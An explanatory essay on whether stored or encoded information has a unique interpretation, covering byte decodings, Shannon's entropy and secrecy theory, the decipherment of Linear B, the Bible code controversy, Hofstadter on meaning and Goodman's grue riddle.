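# Does Encoded Information Have a Unique Interpretation?

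## What does it mean for stored information to have an interpretation?

A computer file, a page of writing and a pattern of brain activity can all carry information, but only under a rule that links their physical states to what those states stand for. Often more than one rule fits, even for something as small as four bytes of computer memory. Philosophers of language and mind have long asked whether anything makes one of these rules the right one, and versions of the question come up in cryptography, the theory of computation and recent work on trained neural networks.

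### Four bytes, several readings

The four bytes are 42 C8 00 00 in hexadecimal notation, which uses two symbols for each byte, with the letters A to F standing for ten to fifteen. A byte is eight binary digits, so in binary they are 01000010 11001000 00000000 00000000.

Suppose a program treats these 32 bits as a floating-point number, the usual computer format for numbers with a fractional part. *XDR* (Eisler, 2006), an internet standard for moving data between different kinds of machines, defines the first bit as the sign S, the next eight as the exponent E, and the remaining 23 as the fraction F. The number is (−1)^S × 2^(E−127) × 1.F. Here S is 0, so the number is positive. E is 10000101 in binary, or 133, so 2^(E−127) is 2^6, or 64. F is 1001 followed by zeros, so 1.F is 1.1001 in binary, or 1 + 1/2 + 1/16 = 1.5625. The number is 64 × 1.5625, which is exactly 100.

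The same standard has a rule for whole numbers, which puts the most significant byte first. Under that rule, 42 C8 is 17,096, and the two zero bytes to its right multiply it by 65,536 to give 1,120,403,456. Some machines read the bytes in the opposite order, so 42 counts ones, C8 counts 256s, and the total is 66 + 200 × 256 = 51,266. Programmers call the first order big-endian and the second little-endian, the names Cohen (1980) used in *On Holy Wars and a Plea for Peace* for the two sides in a long dispute over which end should be sent first.

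The bytes could instead be text. Latin-1 is a character set for Western European languages, and Indiana University's *What is the Latin-1 (ISO-8859-1) character set?* lists 42 as B, C8 as È and 00 as the null character, which does not print. Read this way, the memory holds "BÈ" and two nulls. A reader who used the Cyrillic set from the same family of standards would get a different second letter.

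The four bytes are a *representation*, a physical or mathematical state that someone takes to carry information. The *content* of a representation is what it is about. A *decoder* is a rule that assigns a content to each possible state of the representation, so the floating-point rule covers every pattern of 32 bits, not just this one. An *interpretation*, or reading, is the content that a decoder assigns to a representation.

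Interpreting stored bytes involves more than decoding them to a number. In Eisler's example, a user called "john" stores a small program written in Lisp, and the bytes 00 00 00 04 occur twice in the file. Both times they decode to the number four, but one four is the length of the word "lisp" and the other is the length of the word "john". A decoder needs the position of the bytes in the file to tell which length they represent. Even when the byte order is fixed, the interpretation can also depend on how the data was declared. Eisler's standard lets a programmer declare a list of named options and store each one as an integer, so 00 00 00 02 is the number 2 under one declaration, the colour red under another, and "executable file" under a third.

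Eisler argues that labeling data with its type would take up space and usually be redundant, because most protocols already specify which type to expect. A sender who wants a label anyway can send a description of the format before the data. But the description is itself written in ASCII, the basic character code for English, so the receiver needs an ASCII decoder to read it.

### Why a measure of information leaves meaning out

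Information theory might look like the place to find out what a message means. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded the field, rules this out on its first page. Messages frequently have meaning, Shannon grants, but their semantic aspects are "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The engineer has to build a system that works for whichever message the sender happens to choose, so what counts is the set of messages the sender could have chosen and how probable each one is. Shannon's measure, entropy, depends on nothing else:

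H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the possible messages, p is the probability of each, and the result is in bits. If all 2^32 patterns of four bytes are equally likely, receiving one conveys 32 bits, whether it came from a thermometer, a bank or a typist.

One of Shannon's own examples can be used to show that entropy does not depend on what signals mean. A source emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter, and the code 0, 10, 110, 111 has exactly that average length. If the letters stood for four orders to a ship, with C meaning "turn south" and D meaning "turn north", swapping those two meanings would make a captain who received C turn north instead of south. The entropy, the code and the frequency of each signal would stay the same. Shannon also proves more generally that a recoding the receiver can reverse does not change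 the entropy of the source.

Meaning can still be important and open to study. *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) separates the problems of communication into three levels: how accurately symbols are transmitted, what they convey, and how they affect the person who receives them.

### Ambiguity in bits

The same mathematics can still measure how ambiguous a representation is, if somebody supplies the possible readings. It does this with *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Shannon used it to measure "the average ambiguity of the received signal" in a noisy channel. Suppose a channel carries 1,000 binary symbols a second, zeros and ones equally often, and flips one in a hundred at random. A receiver who sees a 0 can be 99% sure that the sender sent a 0. The remaining uncertainty is 0.081 bits per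 symbol, or 81 bits a second.

Here the doubt concerns which signal the sender sent. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, moves the doubt to what the signal means, and defines the ambiguity of a representation as H(I|R), where R is the representation and I ranges over its possible interpretations. Written out:

H(I|R) = −Σ p(r) Σ p(i|r) log₂ p(i|r)

The inner sum gives the uncertainty about the interpretation for a particular state r, and the outer sum averages this uncertainty over the possible states.

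If a reader thinks the four readings of 42 C8 00 00 (the floating-point number, the two integers and the text) are equally likely, the inner sum is −4 × 1/4 × log₂(1/4), which is 2 bits. If the reader then learns that the program stores a floating-point number at that address, one reading has probability 1 and the uncertainty is 0. Weaker evidence might leave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which give 1.75 bits. If half the four-byte words in a file have 2 bits of uncertainty and the other half have none, the conditional entropy is 1 bit per word. In practice, two binary digits are just enough to label which of four equally likely decoders to use. Noise does not cause this ambiguity, which can exist even when the bytes arrive intact.

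The calculation needs a list of readings and a probability for each, and neither is in the bytes. We can easily add a fifth reading, as a little-endian floating-point number, which gives about 7.2 × 10^−41. Five equally likely readings leave 2.32 bits instead of 2. Most programmers would give this fifth reading a very low probability, but they would be relying on their knowledge of what files usually contain.

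The problem is worse if any lookup table counts as a decoder. If a representation has four states and four possible contents, there are 24 ways to pair them one to one, and a given state goes with each content in exactly six of them. A reader who considers all 24 pairings equally likely has 2 bits of uncertainty about the content both before and after seeing the state. With no limits on the decoder, the representation therefore provides no information about its content. (Long messages with a known statistical structure can provide some, which is why codebreaking is possible.) Lässig accepts the dependence on background knowledge, and says that the experiments on neural networks in the same paper measure H(I|R,C), where the added C is the context, which covers the kind of network, its training data, and the property to be decoded.

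The entropy of a reader's interpretations also doesn't measure whether any of them is correct. A reader can be certain of one interpretation, with zero entropy, and be wrong. When entropy is high, there may or may not be a correct interpretation to find.

### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Suppose an engineer finds the four bytes in a copy of a computer's memory, with no documentation. She cannot tell which reading to choose, but only because she lacks evidence. She can get that evidence by finding the program that uses the bytes.

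A much stronger claim would be that all possible evidence leaves the choice open. If the program only copies the four bytes from one place to another, and never adds, prints or compares them, the integer and floating-point readings predict the same behaviour on every run, so watching the program can't distinguish them. But the programmer may remember that the value was a temperature, or may have written "float" in the source code. Anyone making the stronger claim has to show that this evidence also fits both readings equally well. The term *underdetermination* is used both when the evidence at hand fits several interpretations and when all possible evidence does.

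*Indeterminacy* is the claim that no fact makes one of the fitting interpretations correct. For example, a memory chip can power up with a random pattern that happens to be 42 C8 00 00. Nobody wrote the pattern and no program will read it, so it is hard to see what could make it 100 rather than 51,266. Someone who knew everything about the chip would still be unable to rule out any of the fitting readings.

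Indeterminacy does not follow from underdetermination. Nobody will ever discover whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but the number was either even or odd. An argument from underdetermination to indeterminacy needs the extra premise that the facts in question consist in nothing beyond what evidence could reveal. That premise is absurd for Caesar's hair but much more tempting for meaning, because it would be strange for a word to mean something that no use of the word could ever reveal. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that there is sometimes no fact of the matter about which translation between languages is correct. Whether he was entitled to that conclusion depends largely on the extra premise.

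### When two readings are really one

Some differences between readings are harmless because they change only names or codes and leave every claim about the world as it was. Such a change is a *relabelling*. For example, a weather service that converts its records from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so that "100 °C" becomes "212 °F", changes every number but still reports the same temperatures. Converting between Shannon's units of information is also a relabelling. A decimal digit is about 3⅓ bits, so the conversion only multiplies the figures by a constant. Writing the four bytes in binary instead of hexadecimal relabels the representation itself.

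The two temperature scales can also produce a real disagreement. Suppose the memory holds the number 100 and the log does not record the scale. If the scale is Celsius, the water at the sensor is at its sea-level boiling point. If it is Fahrenheit, the water is at about 37.8 °C, the temperature of a warm bath. These readings cannot both be true, and measuring the water with a thermometer would show which is right. They conflict because only the scale changes, whereas in the first case the number changed with it.

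This suggests testing whether two readings differ by asking if one could be true while the other is false. If that is impossible, it is natural to count them as one reading. The test works well for units and notations. It has trouble with reinterpretations that preserve the truth value of every sentence but seem to change what the sentences are about. Philosophers disagree over whether these are mere relabellings or rival interpretations.

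### What a unique reading would take

A *constraint* is anything that an acceptable interpretation must respect. A representation has a unique interpretation when exactly one interpretation satisfies all the constraints, counting interpretations that differ only in their labels as one. Uniqueness therefore depends on the constraints. For example, 42 C8 00 00 has one interpretation, the number 100, under the floating-point rule in Eisler's standard, but many without that rule. If anything could serve as a constraint, uniqueness would be easy to achieve, since we could simply require the answer to be 100. A claim of uniqueness needs a reason for applying its constraints other than that they produce the preferred answer.

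Several things might determine the interpretation of stored information. One is context, such as the agreement between sender and receiver that Eisler's protocols rely on. Another is redundancy, the degree to which a language restricts what can come next. Shannon put it at roughly 50% for ordinary English, counting patterns up to about eight letters long, and a decoding that breaks those patterns is suspect. A third is simplicity, which would favour a short rule over a long table of special cases. Some philosophers look to how people use a sign or what they intend by it. Others look to the causes that connect a sign to a thing, or to the natural kinds into which the world may already divide. For physical devices, the causal organisation of the parts is a candidate. For living things and artefacts, another is the function that a state acquired through evolution, learning or design. Lässig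 proposes relational structure, the pattern of similarities and differences among a system's own states.

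## When does a coded message determine its own decoding?

Someone who intercepts a secret message has the marks, called the ciphertext, but not the decoder that would turn them back into the original message, called the plaintext. The key is the secret that picks out one decoder from a family of them. The ciphertext alone may be enough to recover the plaintext, or it may give no help at all, depending on how many decoders the interceptor has to consider and how often a wrong one would produce something that makes sense.

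### A cipher that fits every message

In a one-time pad, the sender and receiver share a random string of letters as long as the message. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender adds each key letter to the matching letter of the message, taking away 26 if the total passes 25. The receiver subtracts the key, adding 26 if the result falls below zero. Here are two decryptions of the ciphertext EQNVZ:

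| | Letters | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | EQNVZ | 4, 16, 13, 21, 25 |
| One possible key | XMCKL | 23, 12, 2, 10, 11 |
| Message under that key | HELLO | 7, 4, 11, 11, 14 |
| Another possible key | TQURI | 19, 16, 20, 17, 8 |
| Message under that key | LATER | 11, 0, 19, 4, 17 |

The first letter of HELLO comes from 4 − 23 + 26 = 7, or H, and the first letter of LATER comes from 4 − 19 + 26 = 11, or L. Subtracting any five-letter string from EQNVZ gives a key that decodes EQNVZ to that string, so all 11,881,376 five-letter strings are possible messages.

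Shannon gave the general condition in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). A cipher has *perfect secrecy* if, for every message M and ciphertext E,

P(M|E) = P(M)

Seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message. The one-time pad meets this condition because, for each message, exactly one key produces EQNVZ, and all keys are equally likely. EQNVZ is therefore equally probable whether the message was HELLO or LATER. An interceptor who thought HELLO ten times as likely as LATER before seeing EQNVZ should still think so afterwards. In terms of conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the message is the same with the ciphertext as without it.

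Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as there are possible messages, because some key must decrypt a given ciphertext to each possible message, and each key decrypts it to only one. This is why a one-time pad has to be as long as the message.

The key also has to be used only once. Suppose the sender encrypts LATER with XMCKL as well, which gives IMVOC. An interceptor can subtract EQNVZ from IMVOC, and the key cancels out, leaving the difference between the two messages (4, 22, 8, 19, 3). She can then test a guess at the first message by adding these numbers to it and checking whether the result is readable. If she guesses HELLO, the second message comes out as LATER. If she guesses WATER, it comes out as AWBXU, so she can reject the guess.

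Perfect secrecy is a clear case of underdetermination without indeterminacy. Nobody can work out from EQNVZ alone whether the message was HELLO or LATER, but the sender did write one of them, and the receiver can use the key to find out which.

### How much ciphertext is enough?

Most ciphers use a key much shorter than the messages. For these, Shannon used the redundancy of the language to work out roughly how much ciphertext it takes to leave only one sensible reading. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. But readers of ordinary English can often guess the next letter, and a common estimate is that each letter carries only about 1.5 bits once long-range patterns are counted. The redundancy, D, is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, so only about one in 2^(3.2N) strings of N letters is English.

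Now suppose the analyst tries every key. If the key has an entropy of H(K) bits, there are about 2^H(K) keys to try. Shannon's simplifying assumption is that a wrong key turns the ciphertext into a more or less random string. The expected number of wrong keys that produce English is then

2^H(K) × 2^(−DN) = 2^(H(K) − DN)

This falls to one when N = H(K)/D, which Shannon called the *unicity distance*.

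Take simple substitution, the cipher of newspaper puzzles, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout. There are 26! keys, about 4 × 10^26, so H(K) = log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits. Dividing by 3.2 gives about 28 letters. With Shannon's lower figure of 50% redundancy, D would be 2.35 and the distance about 38. Shannon compared the theory with the experience of puzzle solvers, and reported that 30 letters nearly always have a single solution, while with 20 it is usually easy to find several. (A short text may not contain Z, say, which leaves that part of the key open without affecting the reading.)

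Past this point, the expected number of wrong keys that yield English falls quickly. For a ciphertext of 200 letters, it is about 2^(−552), or 10^(−166).

The unicity distance is an average, and particular messages can stay ambiguous for longer. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys and a unicity distance of about a letter and a half. But the five-letter message MROOB decrypts to JOLLY with a shift of three and to CHEER with a shift of ten. Such coincidences are much more common for single words than for long passages, because the 3.2-bit figure applies to connected text, and a lone word has no surrounding words to limit what it could be.

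The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows what family of ciphers the sender used. Some uncertainty about this makes little difference. If there are a thousand equally likely families with keys of similar size, choosing among them adds about ten bits to the key, so the analyst needs about three more letters. But if the analyst allows any rule whatsoever, no message is long enough to eliminate every alternative. With a one-time pad, for example, each letter of an English message adds 4.7 bits of key but only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so the gap widens by 1.5 bits per letter and the pad has no unicity distance.

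Somebody could insist that a 200-letter puzzle solved by simple substitution was really encrypted with a one-time pad and contains a different message. The analyst cannot refute this from the ciphertext. But a random pad would have about one chance in 10^166 of producing a ciphertext that a simple substitution turns into English, so she can safely ignore the claim unless the sender chose the pad deliberately to mislead her.

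The analyst also needs to know the language, since D depends on its statistics, and the message has to be meaningful in that language. A random password has no redundancy, and a well-compressed file has very little. An analyst who tries every key on an encrypted password will get a long list of candidates and have no way to tell which is correct.

### Linear B

Palace scribes in Bronze Age Greece and Crete kept accounts on clay tablets in a script now called Linear B. The scribes were not trying to hide anything, but by the twentieth century nobody knew the sounds of the signs or the language they recorded, and there was no bilingual text. The decipherment is therefore a good test of whether redundancy can determine the decoding when the language is unknown at the start, contrary to one of Shannon's assumptions.

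The American archaeologist Carl Blegen found the archive room of the palace at Pylos on his first day of digging there in 1939. Antigone's *Cracking the Code of Linear B* (2024) reports that about 600 tablets were found that year and emphasizes the work of Blegen's student Emmett Bennett, who completed a study of the signs from photographs in 1947. Decipherment could not begin without such a study, because two marks that look slightly different may be two signs or one sign in two people's handwriting, and a wrong decision would corrupt every count that relied on it.

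Bennett and others also separated the signs that spell words from the ideograms, pictures that stand for goods such as wheat or pots. About 85 spelling signs remained. *Linear B Tablet from Pylos* explains that this is too many for an alphabet and suggests a syllabary, in which a typical sign stands for a consonant plus a vowel.

The classicist Alice Kober then found a way to relate the signs to one another without knowing how any of them sounded. She noticed groups of words that were identical except at the end, and argued that the language had inflections, endings that change with gender, number or case. The University of Cambridge illustrates the argument with the Italian for "good", *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine. A syllabary would spell these bu-o-no and bu-o-na. The signs for no and na look unrelated, but they must share a consonant.

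A second adjective, *caro* and *cara* ("dear"), makes it possible to start a grid. The signs ro and ra share a consonant by the same reasoning, while no and ro share a vowel because both are masculine endings. An analyst who has never heard Italian can work this out, put no and na in one row and ro and ra in the next, and line up the columns by gender. Kober had begun such a grid for Linear B when she died in 1950 (PRI, 2013). Michael Ventris, an English architect, extended it.

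The grid greatly reduces the number of possible decoders. A perfect grid with 12 consonants and 5 vowels would have 60 signs. Without the grid, there are 60! ways to match signs to syllables, which is about 272 bits of key. With it, the analyst only has to match the 12 rows to consonants and the 5 columns to vowels, which is about 36 bits. Ventris's real grid was incomplete and contained mistakes, so it reduced the key by less than this, but he could still learn a great deal from a single correct guess.

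Ventris still needed outside evidence, since any assignment of consonants to rows and vowels to columns would fit the grid equally well. According to Chadwick (1970), the linguist who became his collaborator, Ventris guessed that one sign was a because it was very common at the beginning of words, as a plain vowel would be in a syllabary. Two others resembled the signs for na and ti in a later script from Cyprus whose sounds scholars already knew. The grid then gave ni as the value of the sign in the row of na and the column of ti.

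One word on the Knossos tablets now read *a-?-ni-?*, and the grid put the missing second sign in the *i* column. This suggested *a-mi-ni-so*, for Amnisos, the harbour town of Knossos. With the value *so*, and *no* from the grid for the middle sign, Ventris read another word as *ko-no-so*, Knossos. Each guess also assigned values to signs in words he had not yet considered, and could easily have turned those words into nonsense. Instead, more and more of them read as Greek. Ventris had expected a relative of Etruscan, so it is hard to argue that he had built Greek in from the start.

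However, the loose spelling of Linear B raised a serious objection. The script uses the same signs for l and r, and usually leaves out a consonant at the end of a syllable, so pa-te can be *patēr*, "father", or *pantes*, "all". A decoder this permissive might find Greek in anything. Palaima (2017) describes how one critic, Young, took the many possible readings of each spelling as a sign that Ventris had deluded himself and that his followers were keeping up an elaborate illusion. Palaima himself thinks the looseness was simply an economical feature of the script. In Shannon's terms, Young had a point, because if more strings count as Greek, there is less redundancy, and ruling out a false reading takes more text.

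A tablet from Pylos, now known as the Tripod Tablet, provided a better test than more text of the same kind because it lists vessels with a drawing and a number beside each name. When Blegen applied Ventris's sound values, the word next to a three-legged cauldron and the number 2 read ti-ri-po-de, "two tripods", and the word next to a single one read ti-ri-po. The word for a jar with four handles was qe-to-ro-we, "four-eared". The word for jars with three handles began with tri-, and the word for a jar with none was a-no-we, "without ears". Blegen wrote to ask Ventris whether coincidence could be ruled out.

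This one tablet could very nearly confirm Ventris's decipherment. According to *PY Ta 641*, an article named after the tablet's catalogue number, Ventris had completed the decipherment before he saw the tablet, and only Blegen had seen it when he tried Ventris's values on it. Ventris therefore could not have adjusted them to suit the drawings. Loose spelling might let a string of syllables be read as some Greek word, but it would not make that word match the number of handles on the vessel drawn beside it.

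Judson, in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, calls the decipherment "ongoing", since some signs still have no agreed value. We would expect this if the values come from patterns of use, because a sign that occurs in only a handful of words provides few patterns.

### Why Linear A still resists

Linear B grew out of an older Cretan script, Linear A, and shares many of its signs. If the shared signs kept roughly the same sounds, scholars can already pronounce much of Linear A. They can't understand it, because nobody has convincingly identified its language.

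About 7,400 signs of Linear A survive. A simple substitution cipher in English can be solved from only 28 letters, but the analyst can recognise the right key because she knows what English looks like. With an unknown language she has no such test, and even if she knew the sound of every sign, she could not understand the sentences. Most of the inscriptions are also short, and many are lists of names and goods, so there are fewer chances to find the same word with different endings, as Kober did in Linear B.

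Readers can still recover a little of Linear A's meaning. Several accounts end with a word that would read *ku-ro* if its signs had their Linear B values, and the number beside it is often the sum of the numbers above. The word almost certainly means something like "total". This arithmetic check does not depend on the language, but very few other words can be checked this way.

Many people have proposed a language for Linear A. The difficulty is that a determined decipherer can try dozens of ancient languages and, by taking a few liberties with the sounds and meanings, will find some matches in most of them.

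### The Bible code

The effect of this kind of freedom is easiest to measure in a dispute about the Book of Genesis. Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg, in *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (1994), claimed that the Hebrew text contains coded references to people who lived thousands of years after its composition. The decoder starts at some letter and picks out letters at equal intervals from there, forwards or backwards, ignoring spaces.

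This produces words, as we should expect. Genesis has 78,064 letters, which allow about 1.5 billion such sequences of five letters. Hebrew has 22 letters, so there are about 5.2 million possible five-letter strings. If the letters were random and equally common, each string would appear about 300 times. The three men accepted that any long text contains hidden words, and even related words close together. In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle*, McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues (1999) found "mail" near "bombs" in the manifesto of the Unabomber, who killed people with parcel bombs.

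In 1994, Witztum and his co-authors claimed that related words hidden in the text of Genesis lie closer together than expected by chance. They took 32 famous rabbis from an encyclopedia and paired each rabbi's names and nicknames with his dates of birth or death. They measured how close each name came to its dates in the hidden sequences, then repeated the measurement after randomly shuffling the dates among the rabbis. Names and dates were closer in the correct pairing than in almost every shuffled one, and they reported a significance level of 1 in 60,000.

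McKay and colleagues traced the result to the list of names. Rabbis have many appellations, with variant spellings and acronyms, and the experiment used fewer than half of those available. The bibliographer who said he had prepared the list later acknowledged relying on scholarly intuition, and said he might decide some cases differently a second time. To test how much this mattered, McKay's group kept 83 of the appellations, deleted 20 and added 29, and argued that each change was at least as reasonable as some choice on the original list. With the new list, the rabbis' names and dates were no longer unusually close in Genesis, but they were unusually close in a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*, at a significance level of one in a million.

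A result with a probability of 1 in 60,000 provides log₂ 60,000, or about 16, bits of evidence if the experimenters had no choices to make. Sixteen optional nicknames, each either included or left out, allow 65,536 lists. If the lists behaved independently, someone who tried them all could expect about one to do as well as the published list by luck. Real lists overlap, so it would take more than sixteen options to find such a list, but McKay's group changed 49 appellations. Leaving out just four of the 32 rabbis also weakened the result from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30.

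None of this proves that anyone tuned the list, so McKay's group looked at other choices the experimenters had made, such as how to write a date in Hebrew. The original experiment used three forms of the date, and each did very well on at least one of the two lists of rabbis that Witztum's team had compiled. Five other forms that Hebrew writers use did badly on both lists. McKay's group also tried dozens of small changes to the measure of distance, and most of them weakened the result. McKay and colleagues call this strong evidence of tuning, though they decline to put a number on it or to say how the tuning came about.

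They also asked a historian, Simcha Emanuel, to prepare names for the same 32 rabbis without looking at the original list. The 1994 test gives four scores, from slightly different versions of the analysis, and small values count as evidence for a code. Without a code, each score should be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, though the lowest of the four would tend to be small by chance. The lowest score was 0.233 for Emanuel's list and 0.404 for a fresh set of rabbis. When Emanuel imitated the style of the earlier list, the lowest was 0.254. After the group pointed out some remaining differences in style and he revised it, the lowest was 0.017, or an overall significance level of 0.066 after correcting for the four scores. This result is the most favourable to the code, but it is still thousands of times weaker than the published claim.

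Witztum replied that the original names followed rules and that the *War and Peace* list broke them. McKay and colleagues answered that most of these rules first appeared in a letter written nine or ten years after the lists, and that the original list broke them too. According to the article *Bible code*, Witztum also claimed to have learned from an interview with an expert who worked for McKay that some of the group's experiments had confirmed the code. Whatever the expert said, the *War and Peace* result is hard to dismiss. Tolstoy presumably did not hide the death dates of rabbis in a novel for his translator to preserve, so the "message" there must come from the choice of names.

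### Is the meaning in the message?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asks whether meaning is located in a message or in whoever decodes it. He divides a message into three layers. The *frame message* is whatever makes a finder suspect that an object is a message, such as the neat rows of repeated marks on a Linear B tablet. The *outer message* is the set of clues to how to build a decoder, such as the number of signs and the pattern of word endings. The *inner message* is the content that the sender intended.

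A sender can't put the decoding instructions in the inner message, because nobody can read them until they have a decoder. Eisler's format descriptions have the same limitation, since the receiver must already know ASCII to read them. The sender can only leave clues and hope that the finder notices them.

This seems to support the view that no message has any meaning of its own. A record makes no music without a player, and on this view the decoder always contributes part of the content. Hofstadter replies that if a message always needed separate information about how to decode it, that information would need further instructions, and so on without end, and nobody could ever understand anything. But people do understand messages. He argues that they can because brains are physical objects, which operate by the laws of physics and need no instructions to do so. If intelligent beings in general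 would be led to the same decoding, he thinks it is reasonable to treat the meaning as a property of the message.

His example is a record of Bach sent into space. Aliens who found it might work out that the groove encodes vibrations, and the patterns in the music would be evidence that they were right. He contrasts it with a recording of John Cage's *Imaginary Landscape No. 4*, in which performers turn the dials of twelve radios. Much of the piece's interest depends on knowing twentieth-century music and its conventions, which aliens would have little hope of working out from the sounds.

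Unicity distance gives Hofstadter's argument some precise support. If a short rule turns thousands of marks into a highly patterned text, an unrelated short rule is very unlikely to do the same, so anyone who searches through short rules will tend to find the same one. The aliens would still need to share our sense of which rules are short and to recognise the pattern when they found it. Human intelligence and all the surviving clues have not been enough for scholars to decipher Linear A.

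Even when redundancy helps a receiver decode a message, it may leave some ambiguity. The Bach record has exactly the same entropy played backwards as forwards, so the aliens can't work out which way to turn it by counting bits. They might notice that harpsichord notes start suddenly and die away in one direction, and swell and stop abruptly in the other, but they would need to know how plucked strings behave to tell which direction is right.

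There is a bigger gap between a text and what its words refer to. In the spring of 1942, American codebreakers were reading parts of Japanese naval messages about an attack on a place called "AF". They suspected that AF was Midway Island, but some officers in Washington were not convinced. So the codebreakers arranged for Midway to report by radio, in plain English, that its water distillation plant had broken down. Soon afterwards, a Japanese message said that AF was short of fresh water.

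More ciphertext of the same kind might not have shown the codebreakers which island AF was. If the Japanese had swapped the code names of two islands, they could have sent messages with the same frequencies and grammar, and the codebreakers would have recovered those messages just as easily. To identify AF, the codebreakers had to make something happen on one of the islands.

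## Do past cases determine the rule they follow?

An analyst who has solved the first 200 letters of a substitution cipher expects the same key to work on letter 201, but the sender could have switched keys there without changing the first 200. Anyone who extends a pattern from old cases to new ones takes a similar risk. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies expecting one continuation over another. Saul Kripke, another American philosopher, asked what makes it true that a person was following one rule all along rather than another that fits the same cases.

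### Green and grue

Goodman presented his "new riddle of induction" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from examined cases to unexamined ones. The riddle uses a future time t, say the start of 2040. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. It is *bleen* if someone examines it before t and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

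An object is grue if it is either green and first examined before 2040, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. If examined cases support a generalisation by fitting it, they support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations conflict over an emerald first dug up in 2041, which would be blue under the first and green under the second.

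All emeralds can be grue in Goodman's sense without any of them changing colour, if the ones examined before 2040 are green and the others are blue. Kowalenko (2012) separates Goodman's definition from a version in which a thing is grue if it is green and the time is before t, or blue and the time is t or later. In that version, "all emeralds are grue" implies that every emerald turns blue at t.

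The tie is exact in terms of probability. Let E be the observation that all the emeralds examined so far are green. Both hypotheses give E a probability of 1, so Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, leaves the odds between them where they started:

P(all green | E) / P(all grue | E) = P(all green) / P(all grue)

Someone who thought the green hypothesis was a million times as likely as the grue hypothesis before looking at any emeralds should still think so after looking at ten thousand, so the preference for green has to come from something other than the emeralds.

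It is tempting to disqualify "grue" because its definition mentions a date. Goodman's reply was that this depends on which words we start with:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines it before t | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examines it before t | bleen | grue |

A person who grew up speaking of grue and bleen could use the same table to define our words. She would say a thing is green if it is grue and someone examines it before t, or if it is bleen and nobody does, so for her the definition of "green" is the one that refers to a date.

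Binary digits make the symmetry easy to check. One digit records a thing's colour (0 for green, 1 for blue), and a second records whether someone examines it before t (0 if so, 1 if not). Adding the two digits and ignoring any carry gives 0 for grue things and 1 for bleen things. Adding the second digit again gives back the colour. Each vocabulary is therefore a reversible recoding of the other, and the definitions alone give no reason to treat either as basic.

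### Entrenchment

Speaks (2006) explains in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* that Goodman thought the older problem of justifying induction, which goes back to David Hume, had no solution and did not need one. We justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of deduction, and Goodman held that those rules are good because they fit the inferences we accept on reflection. He thought induction needed rules of the same sort. The grue example shows that "expect whatever has held so far to go on holding" cannot be the whole rule.

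Goodman adds a criterion based on how people have used words in the past. A predicate is a word such as "green" that applies to things, and to *project* it is to extend it from examined things to unexamined ones. A predicate is well *entrenched* if people have often projected it, or projected others that apply to exactly the same things. People have projected "green" far more often than "grue", so when hypotheses using them conflict, Goodman rejects the one with "grue". New scientific terms can still become established if they have no better entrenched rival or if they inherit some entrenchment from related terms.

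This seems to make good reasoning an accident of linguistic history. If a community had always projected "grue", its members would be just as entitled to expect a blue emerald in 2041 as we are to expect a green one. Goodman accepted that entrenchment makes predicates the right ones to project, and did not think we had entrenched them because they were already right. His account may accurately describe how we choose between hypotheses, but it gives neither community a reason to think its prediction will turn out to be right.

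### If nobody had looked

A diner who has only seen lobsters on a plate should not conclude that lobsters in the sea are red. Cooking turned the ones she saw red, so they are a bad sample. Frank Jackson argued in 1975 that grue inferences go wrong in a similar way, because examining an emerald affects whether it is grue. An emerald that someone dug up and found to be green would still have been green if nobody had examined it. But it would not have been grue, because an unexamined emerald is grue only if it is blue.

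Grue speakers can offer their own counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. They can claim that if nobody had examined the emerald, it would have been blue, and therefore still grue. *Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) defends Jackson's approach against two forms of this objection.

Adina Roskies argued that any way of coming to know Jackson's counterfactuals would beg the question against someone who accepts rival counterfactuals. Warren answers that both sides can accept that "green" is definable from "grue" and "bleen", but they disagree about the world. Someone who thinks an emerald's colour depends on whether anybody looks at it has a different theory of minerals and light from ours, and we may use what we know about minerals and light to reject it.

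Christopher Dorst's objection concerns the meaning of counterfactuals. On the usual account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible situations with A that are most similar to the actual one. Dorst says a grue speaker would judge similarity differently and count a situation in which the emerald is unexamined and blue as closer. Warren replies that anyone who used "similar" and "would" this way would not mean what we mean by them, so the disagreement would only be verbal.

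The reply to Roskies seems right but incomplete. People do use what they know about optics when they evaluate a prediction about emeralds. But our theory of light also generalises from examined cases, and a rival theory in which unexamined minerals reflect light differently would fit the same data. Warren recognises this and relies on general explanatory reasoning to favour our theory, but this leaves open what makes one explanation better than another that fits equally well. The reply to Dorst may settle what "would" means, but a grue speaker who bets on a blue emerald in 2041 also disagrees with us about what colour the emerald will be.

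### Similarity

Quine thought that we project "green" because green things resemble one another more than grue things do. In *Natural Kinds* (1969), he argued that people are born with a sense of similarity and that natural selection explains why it works as well as it does. Animals that grouped things badly made bad predictions and tended to die before they could breed.

But natural selection has only acted on predictions whose outcomes are already in the past. An animal whose sense of similarity was going to change in 2040 would have survived just as well as other animals so far. Quine did not claim otherwise, and he was willing to use the results of induction, including the theory of evolution, to explain why induction works.

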